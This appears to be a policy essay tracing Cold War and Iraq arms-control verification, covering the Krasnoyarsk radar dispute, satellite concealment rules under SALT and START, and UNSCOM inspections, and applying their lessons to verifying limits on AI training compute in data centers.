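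The analysts estimated the radar's age by comparing it with others whose construction they had watched from the start. The transmitter was at the stage that one at Pechora, in northern Russia, had reached about two and a half years after work began there. The Soviet Union had therefore been building at Abalakovo for about two to two and a half years before the United States noticed, even though the receiver was as tall as a 25-story building.

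The site was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border. The antennas pointed northeast, across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory, and would have closed a gap in the country's early-warning coverage. If this was an early-warning radar, both its location and its orientation broke the rule.

### Testing the satellite-tracking claim

The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites and spacecraft. Analysts could compare the radar with other Soviet radars whose purposes they already knew. The tilts below come from the same American report, and the wavelengths come from Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002).

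| | Krasnoyarsk | Early warning | Satellite tracking | Moscow missile defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna tilt | 20° | 20° | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, used together | 25° or 30° |
| Wavelength | 1.5–2 meters, judging by its type | Mostly 1.5–2 meters | 1.5–2 meters | About 0.1 meters or less |
| Where the treaty allowed it | – | New ones only on the edge, facing outward | Anywhere | Near Moscow |

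The tilt was evidence against the Soviet claim. An antenna tilted at 20 degrees covers the sky from the horizon to about 65 degrees up, which is where warheads come in. Satellites also pass overhead, so the known satellite-tracking radars used several antennas at different angles to cover the whole sky, while Krasnoyarsk had only the low-angle one.

Analysts could not tell from its wavelength whether the Krasnoyarsk radar was meant for early warning or for tracking satellites, because the Soviet Union used similar wavelengths for both. The wavelength was evidence against missile defense, because for antennas of the same size, a beam at 1.5–2 meters is 15 to 20 times as wide as one at 0.1 meters and locates a warhead much less precisely. But Krasnoyarsk never operated, so analysts had to infer its wavelength from its resemblance to the radar at Pechora.

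The direction the radar faced was the weakest part of the Soviet cover story. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) reports that Soviet officials said the radar would track crewed spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk. Both launch sites are far west of Krasnoyarsk, and the radar faced northeast. American analysts concluded that it could not observe the launches, the entry into orbit or the landings.

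The Soviet claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites was partly true. Podvig thinks it would certainly have tracked them as well, since the Soviet Union planned to use all its large radars for that. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, and Soviet officials had already identified similar radars as early-warning ones, which made it much harder to describe the new radar as something else.

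### Disagreement over its military value

Most American experts agreed that the radar was illegal, but they disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said such radars were the foundation of any territorial defense. Twenty senators told President Reagan in 1988 that the radar was probably meant to manage a missile defense battle, because it was very powerful and stood near important missile bases. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union had given up at least six minutes of warning by building it inland, which seemed a strange choice for a warning radar.

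The CIA was less sure. Robert Gates, then its deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that the radar was a large fixed target and that nuclear explosions might blind it. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reports that some analysts therefore thought it less suitable for missile defense than others did. Gates's colleague Lawrence Gershwin said the radar could feed tracking data to a missile defense, but that this did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) went further and called the whole dispute a matter of interpreting intent.

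The space-tracking exception depended on intent, but the rest of the rule did not. A new early-warning radar in the middle of Siberia was a violation even if nobody connected it to an interceptor. The United States could therefore identify the violation without settling how useful the radar would be in a war.

### Six years of argument

The United States took its complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body in Geneva that handled disputes under the treaty. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides had resolved the matter. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". The Reagan administration described the radar as "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and as a definite one in February 1985.

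Soviet officials knew the complaint was right. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward. By the following spring the public could check too, because a Swedish company had sold a satellite photograph of the site to Jane's Defence Weekly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

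In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress, four of their staff and two scientists spend four hours at the Krasnoyarsk radar site. The visitors, the first Westerners there, took about 1,000 photographs, collected concrete samples and found a shoddy building at least two years from completion, with no protection against nuclear blast. The delegation announced that the radar did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports. The State Department replied that their findings had not changed its view.

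The State Department had the better argument. Poor concrete was some evidence against a battle-management radar, though The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* objected that Soviet military equipment was often crude and that any radar has to stand above ground. But the treaty rule did not mention concrete. It banned early-warning radars at this location, and Anthony Battista, a congressional staff member on the visit, thought early warning was the most likely purpose. The visit gave the delegation a great deal of new detail that had little bearing on the violation.

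The Soviet Union also made counter-charges about two new American phased-array radars, one in service at Thule in Greenland and one under construction at Fylingdales in England. Neither place is on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernizing old radars at existing sites. The counter-charges had some substance, because the treaty restricted *future* radars without making clear how much of an old one a country could replace before it counted as new. The Soviet Union repeatedly proposed that both sides mothball their radars and drop their claims. In the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, written in November 1987, six senior Soviet officials considered two further offers. The first was to stop all work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States did the same in Britain and agreed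 to talks about its radars. The second, a last resort, was to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years.

By July 1988 the Soviet Union was saying it had stopped work on the radar, and it later offered to turn the site into a space research center. The U.S. negotiating instructions, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, instead called for demolishing both buildings and blowing up the foundations. The United States also refused to conclude the treaty Mikhail Gorbachev wanted on long-range weapons until the radar was gone.

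In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State James Baker that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar and that the Soviet Union would dismantle it. The next month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he publicly admitted that it was "an open violation" and said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station". Katayev's note makes that explanation hard to believe, since the Soviet government had the answer in writing almost three years earlier.

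### Why the Soviet Union built it inland

Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who both worked on Soviet arms control policy, later explained the choice of site in an account quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A legal radar covering the northeast would have had to stand somewhere like Norilsk, in the Arctic, where the weather was harsh and there was no infrastructure for a large construction project. Krasnoyarsk was cheaper, and the Soviets could use space tracking as a cover story. Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the decision in favor of Krasnoyarsk, and the government approved the plan in September 1979.

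Both men were insiders and might have preferred an embarrassing explanation to a sinister one. Still, their account matches both what Shevardnadze told the Americans and Podvig's history of the radar network. In their account, the Soviets accepted a worse warning radar to save money, which also explains the six lost minutes. The senators were right that the radar violated the treaty, but probably wrong to assume that nobody would accept a worse one without a secret reason.

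### Which features of a data center could serve the same purpose

The radar rule worked because it used features that were visible from outside, affected what the radar could do and were almost impossible to change later. An 86-meter building, for example, cannot be turned to face another direction. The obvious features to use in a similar rule for data centers each lack at least one of these advantages.

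| Feature | What it suggests | Permitted uses that share it | Rough time needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The most computing the site could do | Ordinary cloud services, cryptocurrency mining, heavy industry | Often years for a large grid connection |
| Liquid cooling | Tightly packed modern chips | Serving AI models to customers, weather forecasting | Months |
| Fast links between large groups of chips | Large training runs | Permitted training, scientific simulation | Days to weeks |

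Power supply is the easiest feature to check from outside, and it limits how much computing a building can do. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt and 40% of peak speed, one megawatt could support about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP in a year would need nearly 80 megawatts, which few buildings have, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 80 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use. As chips become more efficient, the same power supports more computing, so the agreement would have to keep lowering the permitted supply.

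Cooling is less informative, because it shows only that a building contains a lot of hot equipment.

Among a cluster's design features, the links between chips are the closest equivalent to the direction a radar antenna faces, because they affect which jobs the cluster can do well. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips keep exchanging updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is about 200 gigabytes. That takes 4 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second and 160 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Serving a model to customers requires fast links only within each group of chips that holds one copy of the model.

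An agreement could therefore create a class of data centers for serving customers only, and forbid fast links among more than a certain number of chips in them. Installing such links would be a violation, whatever the owner intended. The limit could not be very low, because companies already sell systems that join 72 Blackwell chips. Each chip has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so a single system could reach 10^24 FLOP in five or six months, but would need more than four years to reach 10^25. The rule could help with thresholds of 10^25 and above, at least until training methods need much less communication.

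A rule limiting how data centers are designed would require inspectors, because satellite images can reveal some large data centers but not the cables inside them. Even then, technicians could move cables between visits. Companies would also lose the option of using spare capacity for training while customers are asleep, which many like to do.

Krasnoyarsk suggests that any exception for a permitted purpose, such as scientific computing, should require approval before construction, so that a country cannot build first and explain afterwards. The agreement should also say when an upgrade turns an old data center into a new one. Owners replace chips every few years, and without such a rule every replacement could start a dispute like the one over the Fylingdales radar.

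### How long a dispute can last

The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar about five years before it expected the Soviet Union to switch it on. That left time to argue, especially once construction had stopped, and the six-year delay did no military harm because the radar never went into operation. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in a month, or more than 70 in the six years between the radar's discovery and the Soviet admission.

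A compute agreement would need the rule that Ellis asked for and did not get, under which suspect work stops while the two sides argue. Stopping work should be easier with chips than with a half-built radar, since the owner can switch them off. False alarms would cause serious losses, but much smaller ones than waiting for a confession.

The lesson of Krasnoyarsk applies only partly to compute. An agreement can ban certain designs so that verifiers do not have to prove intent, and the best candidates are limits on power and on links between chips. But permitted work shares those features. The links are the more revealing feature, but they are hidden indoors and an operator can change them in days.

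## Watching by satellite when the other side hides

American satellites could photograph the Krasnoyarsk radar because an 86-meter building is very hard to hide, but a missile silo can be hidden under a net and a mobile launcher in a garage. Since the United States and the Soviet Union relied on remote monitoring to check their 1972 agreements, they also had to agree on rules about concealment.

### The rules of 1972

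In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side promises not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it by deliberate concealment. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy of the treaty shows an exception for "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", which neither side has to change. The interim agreement on missile launchers, which the National Academies reprint, has the same clauses. Without the exception, either country could have demanded that the other stop building submarines indoors.

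The wording was open to dispute. A country that complained had to show that the other side was hiding something on purpose, and that this made compliance with a rule in the agreement harder to check. It was legal to cover a weapon that the agreement did not limit, or to use any kind of cover already in normal use in 1972, but nobody had listed those kinds of cover. The two sides also did not define which sensors counted as national technical means. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* (1979) point out that SALT II left this open too.

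Sidney Graybeal, the American member of the joint commission until 1976, thought the vagueness was useful. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), he argued that the Soviet Union could design around a precise definition, while a general one left the United States free to object to later Soviet moves. His argument seems right as long as both sides want to settle complaints.

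### Nets and shelters over missile silos

In the first years of the agreements, the United States complained that Soviet concealment of strategic weapons programs was spreading. By early 1975, American analysts had concluded that the spread had stopped. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence credited the complaints for this, but expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment.

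In early 1977 American analysts saw a large net over a silo that the Soviet Union was converting at a missile test range. The interim agreement barred significant increases in the size of silos, and nobody could measure this one through the net. The Soviet Union maintained that the agreement did not apply to this work, but later took the net down.

The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the United States. American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather out while they worked. Until 1972 the shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet, but from 1973 the crews used prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for 10 days to four weeks. At those rates, the crews would have covered between 50 and 440 silos a year. Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate complaint the Soviet Union had made.

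The United States insisted that the shelters were only for bad weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977, but the Soviet Union still objected, partly because it could not tell silos for single-warhead missiles from silos for missiles with several warheads. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters, and SALT II banned any silo shelter that impeded verification, so the two sides never had to agree on what the shelters had been for.

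Analysts could also measure an uncovered silo by satellite and still misjudge what would fit in it. The United States had expected limits on silo size to keep large new missiles out of old silos, but the Soviet Union then fitted the much larger SS-19 into a slightly enlarged silo for the older SS-11.

### Mobile missiles, decoys and satellite passes

SALT II banned the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying the SS-16, a mobile long-range missile. American officials suspected that some were in service at Plesetsk, a test range in northern Russia. The January 1984 compliance report (Reagan Library, 1984) called this a "probable violation" but described the evidence as "somewhat ambiguous". The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) reached the same conclusion, citing mobile missile activity in four areas that analysts associated with the SS-16. A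 senator's list in the Congressional Record went much further, alleging a covert force of 100 to 200 missiles.

According to Gertz (1986), the administration found in its next report that the Soviet Union was probably removing SS-16s from Plesetsk. According to the hobbyist site Missilery.info, the first two regiments went on duty there in February 1976 and the missiles left service in 1986. If so, the suspicion was correct, and the Soviet Union kept a banned missile in service for about seven years after SALT II was signed while the United States could not prove it. The number of missiles is still uncertain.

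Gertz also reports that the Soviet Union concealed two test silos and a launcher garage at Plesetsk, although Soviet officials had told American negotiators in 1984 that their forces had strict orders not to camouflage missiles or launchers. The senator also listed dummy submarines, concealed submarine construction and tunnels for berthing submarines, but these are accusations by a critic of the treaty.

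There is better evidence of decoys at one base for the SS-20, a shorter-range missile. The CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary* describes canvas panels on supports about 900 meters from the base at Drovyanaya, and says they were probably put up to look like two missile garages. SALT did not limit the SS-20, so the decoys probably broke no rule.

Both governments also timed secret work to avoid each other's satellites, whose orbits they could track. *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (Wilson, 1978) reports that the crew of the Glomar Explorer, trying to raise a sunken Soviet submarine for the CIA, waited for Soviet satellites to pass before lowering equipment into the sea. This was legal too, because the limits on missiles did not cover salvaging a submarine.

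Counting these cases can't show how well concealment worked, because the count omits anything that stayed hidden. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, quotes the reconnaissance expert Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden".

### The KH-11 manual

The KH-11 was an American satellite that took photographs and sent them to the ground within seconds. Older satellites had dropped their film by parachute. Officials told Wilson that the Soviet Union hid nothing from the KH-11 for more than a year because it knew about the satellite but did not realize that it carried cameras.

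In February 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the Soviet Union a copy of the satellite's manual for $3,000. The indictment, as Judge Cummings summarized it on appeal, charged him with handing over the cover page, table of contents and first section in Athens. *Satellite Unchanged From Manual Bought by Soviets, U.S. Officials Say* (Lardner, 1985) reports a CIA official's testimony that the document described the satellite's coverage, its picture quality, how fast the pictures arrived and how quickly the satellite could respond to requests.

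Wilson's sources said the Soviet Union then began moving some weapons out of view when the satellite passed, but they could not be sure that the manual was the only reason. It could move weapons such as SS-20s and Backfire bombers, but not missile silos or submarines under construction, which mattered most for the treaties.

A 1978 column in the Baltimore Evening Sun, *Soviets Seen Bent on Foiling Verification*, linked the loss of the manual to Soviet encryption of radio signals from missile tests. That link is doubtful, because a satellite's camera doesn't record radio signals.

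Six years after the sale, KH-11 photographs showed a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction at a Black Sea shipyard. The satellite took one of them at an angle from 504 miles away. The Soviet Union had known for years what the satellite could do, but it still had to build the carrier where the satellite could photograph it.

### Encrypted missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance to engineers on the ground. These data, called telemetry, were also useful to the other side, because SALT II set limits that photographs could not check. Each country could test and deploy only one new type of light long-range missile, and a missile counted as new if it differed from an existing type by more than 5% in weight or certain other measures. The warhead of an existing type of single-warhead missile also had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, which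 is roughly everything the main rocket stages carry. Otherwise the owner could quickly replace one large warhead with several small ones.

Telemetry could help check the second rule. Suppose the missile's final stage weighs W in total, including a warhead of weight w, and its engine pushes with a constant force. The stage becomes lighter when it releases the warhead, so it accelerates faster. If the acceleration goes from a₁ to a₂, then w/W = 1 − a₁/a₂, ignoring the fuel burned in between. If the acceleration doubles, the warhead was half the total weight. If it rises by only 60%, the warhead was 37.5% of the total and broke the rule.

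SALT II allowed both sides to encrypt telemetry except when this impeded verification. The exception was hard to enforce because, to object to an encrypted signal, the United States would have had to explain why it needed that signal, and so reveal something about which signals it could receive and understand. Graybeal called these discussions a "slippery slope".

The Reagan administration concluded in 1984 that Soviet encryption violated SALT II. Its early 1987 directive, in the State Department's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, described "almost total encryption" of ballistic missile telemetry. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* also alleged that the Soviets jammed American satellites, and it treated both jamming and encryption as interference with national technical means. But the rule against concealment fits encryption better, because a coded signal does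 not affect the equipment that receives it.

The Soviet Union almost certainly encrypted its telemetry. It is less clear how much this impeded verification, but it seems to have delayed American analysts more than it kept them from reaching conclusions. In January 1984 the administration thought that another Soviet missile, the SS-25, was probably an illegal second new type. It also judged, from the one test for which it had data, that the warhead was too light. A year later it had "convincing evidence" from two years of tests that the missile was a new type.

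The dispute still did a lot of damage. Both countries had said they would observe the unratified SALT II treaty. In May 1986 Reagan decided to stop, citing Soviet violations as the main reason, and in November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits.

### What START changed

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, replaced much of this argument with specific duties. It still banned concealment that impeded verification, but it dropped the word "deliberate", so a complaint no longer depended on intent. The human rights group Equipo Nizkor has the text online.

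START reversed the rule for telemetry, so a country no longer had to show that it needed a particular signal from the other side's missile tests. The country testing a missile had to broadcast all its measurements and later give the other side recordings, along with the information needed to interpret them. It could not encrypt or jam the signals, except in a limited number of cases.

START also dealt with mobile missiles, which had caused the trouble at Plesetsk. Each side could ask the other up to seven times a year to display mobile launchers at chosen bases. The host then had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and move the launchers into the open, where satellites could count them. Inspectors could also visit declared sites and count the warheads on a missile, which satellites could not do.

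These rules required much more cooperation than the 1972 ones, and the Soviet Union accepted them only in the last year of its existence. Launchers hidden at an undeclared site could still go undetected, but an empty garage or a missing recording was much easier to judge than an ambiguous photograph.

### Applying the clauses to data centers

| Treaty rule | Could a compute agreement copy it? |
|---|---|
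| No interference with sensors | Yes, for satellites and for instruments inside data centers |
| No concealment that impedes verification | Partly, for outdoor equipment |
| No encryption of test data | No, except for data that the agreement requires |
| Displays on request | Partly, by asking to see particular chips |

An agreement could improve on the 1972 ban on interference by listing the instruments it protects. Governments didn't list their satellites because they wanted to keep them secret, but a data center's operator will know about any power meter or camera on site. Verifiers should assume that the operator also knows how each instrument works, and the instrument has to be effective despite that. The agreement could also require the chips to stop whenever an instrument fails, so that verifiers would not have to prove that someone broke it on purpose.

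A ban on covers is harder to apply to data centers, because they all have roofs, and most have backup generators, fences and guards. An exception for current construction practices, like the one in 1972, would allow all of these. The net over the Soviet test silo was suspicious partly because silos don't normally have nets. A closed building full of servers is normal, so verifiers can't treat it as evidence of evasion.

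The equipment that is useful to keep visible to satellites is outdoors. One of the larger Minuteman shelters covered about 250 square meters. Allowing 3 square meters for each cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips and the space around it, a room that size would hold about 80 cabinets, or nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks. They would need roughly 15 megawatts of power, with transformers, cooling units and probably generators outside the building.

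An agreement could therefore require owners to leave this equipment uncovered at declared sites and to let verifiers photograph the inside of a building before its roof goes on. It should ban covers regardless of the reason given, because owners will often have a good one. Trevithick (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Ballistic Missile Submarines Are Now Cocooned In Nets*, describes nets at a Russian base that are apparently meant to stop drones. A data center's owner might want the same protection.

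Scheduling work between satellite passes would matter less than it did for mobile missiles, because a large data center takes months to build and then stays where it is. But satellites can't see the chips inside. If an owner replaces old chips with faster ones, the building may look the same from above, much as the SS-11 silos looked only slightly different with SS-19s in them. An evader would also have little need for decoys, because verifiers already have thousands of ordinary data centers to look through.

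Encryption cannot be banned in general, because banks, hospitals and ordinary customers depend on it to protect their data, and AI companies depend on it to keep their models from being stolen. START banned it only for a narrow set of measurements from occasional missile tests, and each country could still encrypt the rest of its military communications.

The closest equivalent for compute would be a short list of measurements that operators must hand over in readable form, such as power use and the amount of traffic between groups of chips. Encryption hides what a message contains but not how much data moves. Suppose groups of chips training a large model exchange a 200-gigabyte update every 10 seconds, or 20 gigabytes a second. Sending text to 10,000 customers at 500 bytes a second each takes 5 megabytes a second, 4,000 times less. Verifiers could detect this difference without reading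 any customer's data. Smaller differences would be harder to interpret, and an operator who knows what is being measured may be able to change the pattern.

Compute verification would have to replace START's displays with requests to see particular chips, like the short-notice requests to return a chip that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes. Verifiers would choose the serial numbers from sales records, as they would when checking a first declaration.

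The treaty rules on concealment partly apply to compute. A compute agreement can protect sensors and require that outdoor equipment stay visible and certain data be readable. But data centers normally have roofs and encrypt their traffic, so satellites can't show what the chips inside are doing, even with a ban on concealment.

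## Inspecting against obstruction, as in Iraq after 1991

Satellite photographs and purchase records can show a verifier where to look, but inspectors still have to get inside before the host removes the evidence. For most of the 1990s Iraq tried to keep UN inspectors from doing so, though they still found and destroyed a great deal. Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret, and in 2003 it could not prove that they were gone.

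### What the Security Council allowed

The ceasefire terms, in Resolution 687 of April 1991, required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers, and the means of making them. Inspectors would then supervise their destruction or removal. The IAEA carried out the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), carried out the others and chose the sites for both. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, reported directly to the Security Council, which kept Iraq under an oil embargo and other sanctions.

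In August 1991, after Iraqi guards had kept inspectors away from the calutron magnets, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 707 (1991)* spelled out the inspectors' rights. They could immediately inspect any building, record or vehicle they chose, and fly their own planes and helicopters anywhere in Iraq. Iraq had to stop moving or destroying anything connected with the banned weapons. According to Davis and Kay, inspectors could also stop all traffic into and out of a site while they searched it.

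The inspectors were unarmed, and Iraqi security forces controlled the gates and roads. Whether the inspectors got in often depended on bargaining at the gate and on how firmly the Security Council backed them.

### False declarations and secret destruction

Iraq's declarations improved mainly when inspectors could already disprove them. David Kay, who led the inspection that caught the magnets at Fallujah, describes this pattern in Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). Iraqi officials denied an import if they thought the inspectors knew nothing about it, and otherwise admitted only to the part they thought the inspectors knew about. Invoices from foreign suppliers were therefore very useful, especially when Iraq did not know the inspectors had them.

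On August 4, 1995, Iraq submitted a "full, final and complete" account of its biological program, in which it denied ever putting biological agents into weapons. Thirteen days later it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them, as UNSCOM reported in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq submitted its fifth such account in September 1997. An international panel of experts unanimously found that one incomplete and technically flawed too, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

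Iraq had also destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present, although the Security Council required international supervision. It revealed this only in March 1992. Inspectors then had to work out how much Iraq had destroyed and how much it had kept.

Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 89 operational missiles, but UNSCOM later established that the number was 83. Iraq had added six to cover up secret missile tests and its attempts to build its own missiles. In UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), an inspector says Iraq had bought 819 missiles from the Soviet Union, so a false entry of less than 1% of that total helped hide a production program.

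UNSCOM also found that Iraq had planted, moved and removed pieces of weapons at some of the destruction sites. Other parts of the Iraqi account turned out to be correct, so inspectors could not assume that every claim was false.

### Delays, missing documents and closed sites

In July 1992 Iraq kept an UNSCOM team out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. The commission had reliable information that the building held weapons archives, and inspectors later found signs that someone had removed things during the wait. In March 1996 teams waited up to 17 hours to enter five sites, UNSCOM reports. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside a site that Iraq called "sensitive" filmed guards burning documents and dumping ash into a river, according to the White House.

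If inspectors found a building empty after a delay like this, they couldn't tell whether Iraq had cleared it or there had never been anything there. Frey's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* points out that Iraq could then claim the building had always been empty.

Iraq made the records of its weapons programs hard to find from the start. In the summer of 1991, a "high authority" ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack the important ones, and security officers collected them without giving receipts. Yet Iraq claimed to have destroyed all the records that year.

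Iraq also tried to put some places off limits. In February 1998 it refused unrestricted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad to negotiate, according to Deseret News' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). The resulting agreement, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* reprints, set special procedures for eight presidential sites, although the Security Council had demanded unconditional access in 1991.

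### Four days in a parking lot

Iraq kept moving its documents, so by September 1991 inspectors had found almost none at the weapons sites. Kay then arrived in Baghdad with 45 specialists to look for the nuclear program's records. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that a recent defector had identified the building and even the room where Iraq kept some of the records.

At dawn on September 23 the team searched a design center and found reports on an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress its nuclear core. The reports covered design calculations and experiments with explosives and firing equipment. Iraqi officials confiscated some of the papers.

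The next morning the team searched buildings across the street from hotels where inspectors had stayed for months. It found the personnel and purchasing records of Petrochemical-3, the cover name for the nuclear weapons program. Inspectors walked out with documents and computer disks hidden in their clothes. When they refused to give up the documents, Iraqi guards kept them in the parking lot for four days.

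The team had a satellite telephone, which was unusual in 1991. Members read some documents aloud over it and photographed others, so Iraq could no longer keep the contents secret by taking back the originals. Iraq complained that the inspectors had exceeded their mandate by photocopying the personal files of its industrial staff, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991). According to UNSCOM, the Security Council threatened enforcement action, and Iraq let the team leave with the documents after both sides agreed to copy them.

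The inspectors took about 70,000 pages to Vienna, where analysts used them to reconstruct how Iraq had bought its equipment. The papers also linked the bomb program to Al Atheer, which Iraq had described as a materials research center. During the war, American planners had spared the site's main building because an Iraqi deception made it look unfinished. Kay recalls that they bombed the cafeteria instead. In October Iraq admitted that the site was for weapons work, and by the end of June 1992 Iraqi crews had demolished its production buildings under UN supervision.

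### Surprise visits, aircraft, cameras and tags

At first, IAEA inspectors gave Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of where they were going. In June 1991 Kay decided that giving notice would never work. Iraq had bugged the team's hotel rooms and bus, so he planned the next visit while walking beside noisy roads. He told his Iraqi escorts that the team was going "toward" a base it had already tried to visit, then had his driver make a U-turn to the compound at Fallujah. Some IAEA inspectors complained that he had put them in danger, because other governments might now expect surprise visits from them.

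Aircraft helped inspectors choose sites and watch them. By October 1995 UNSCOM had used an American U-2 spy plane for 269 missions, and its helicopter team had flown more than 600.

UNSCOM also set up permanent monitoring of factories that Iraq could keep but might misuse. By 1995 it had more than 40 video cameras at 16 missile plants, tamper-proof tags on more than 120 pieces of missile equipment, and 19 air samplers at six chemical plants. That year the cameras caught Iraqi technicians still using machines that UNSCOM had ordered Iraq to destroy. Inspectors also found that someone had moved and used four pieces of tagged chemical equipment without permission.

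UNSCOM used sampling to check the short-range missiles that Iraq was allowed to keep. Three times a year, UNSCOM chose 10% of them, which Iraq had to present. A year's random samples would have had a 27% chance of including a single modified missile, and about a 96% chance of including at least one if Iraq had modified ten.

UNSCOM cost about $100 million to operate from 1991 to 1995, not counting the staff, aircraft and equipment that governments lent it. Iraq spent at least 50 times as much on its nuclear program, by Davis and Kay's estimate, which may be too high.

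### Hussein Kamel's defection

In July 1995, after years of denial, Iraq admitted making biological agents. It then threatened to end cooperation unless the Security Council made progress toward lifting sanctions by August 31. On August 7 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, left for Jordan. He had run the banned weapons programs for much of their existence.

Within a week Iraq dropped the deadline and invited Ekeus back to Baghdad, blaming Kamel for hiding information. Iraq then made new admissions but handed over no documents, and Ekeus complained publicly about this on August 20. As his team prepared to leave, an Iraqi minister suggested stopping at a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with computer disks, videotapes and banned missile parts.

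Most of the papers concerned the nuclear program. Others forced Iraq to admit that it had done much more work on the nerve agent VX than it had declared. In September, Iraq also revealed three flight tests of chemical warheads and designs for missiles with a range of up to 3,000 kilometers. The find disproved Iraq's claim to have destroyed its records, but UNSCOM concluded that Iraq was still withholding some, including files from the headquarters of its military industries.

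Two days after the visit to the farm, Ekeus and two colleagues questioned Kamel in Amman for three hours. He told them Iraq had hidden blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers. But he also said, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself.

Kamel was not always reliable. He first said there had been no flight tests of chemical warheads, then that there might have been one. He also denied the 1990 crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel, which Iraq had already admitted. He turned out to be largely right that the weapons were gone, but inspectors could not confirm this from Iraq's records, which were incomplete and partly false.

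### The charge of spying

UNSCOM relied on intelligence agencies for tips and also gave them information. American and British intelligence officers briefed Kay's teams at a separate facility in Bahrain. Kay reported back to them after his missions, on Ekeus's instructions, so that their next tips would be better. He says that much of what the agencies believed about Iraq was wrong and that only people on the ground could correct it. But the inspectors' growing dependence on the agencies also troubled him.

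Iraq accused Kay of being a CIA agent after his team called the US State Department from the parking lot to report its findings, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The UN later apologized for the calls. In January 1998 Iraq accused another American inspector, Scott Ritter, of spying and stopped his team from working.

The most damaging disclosure came a year later, when UN officials leaked that UNSCOM had given American intelligence secret information about Iraq's leaders, including Saddam's whereabouts, and that its chairman at the time, Richard Butler, had known, according to the Inter Press Service (1999). Exchanging information about weapons sites was part of the inspectors' job, but information about Saddam's movements was more useful to someone planning to attack him. The leak made Iraq's objections to inspections of his palaces look less like an excuse.

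Inspections had already stopped in mid-December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, but the leak made it harder to restart them under UNSCOM. France and Russia wanted UNSCOM to have a smaller role, and Arms Control Today said the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

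### Weapons that no longer existed

This time Iraq gave the inspectors prompt access. But Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, found almost no new evidence in Iraq's 12,000-page declaration. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA reported no sign of banned nuclear work. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

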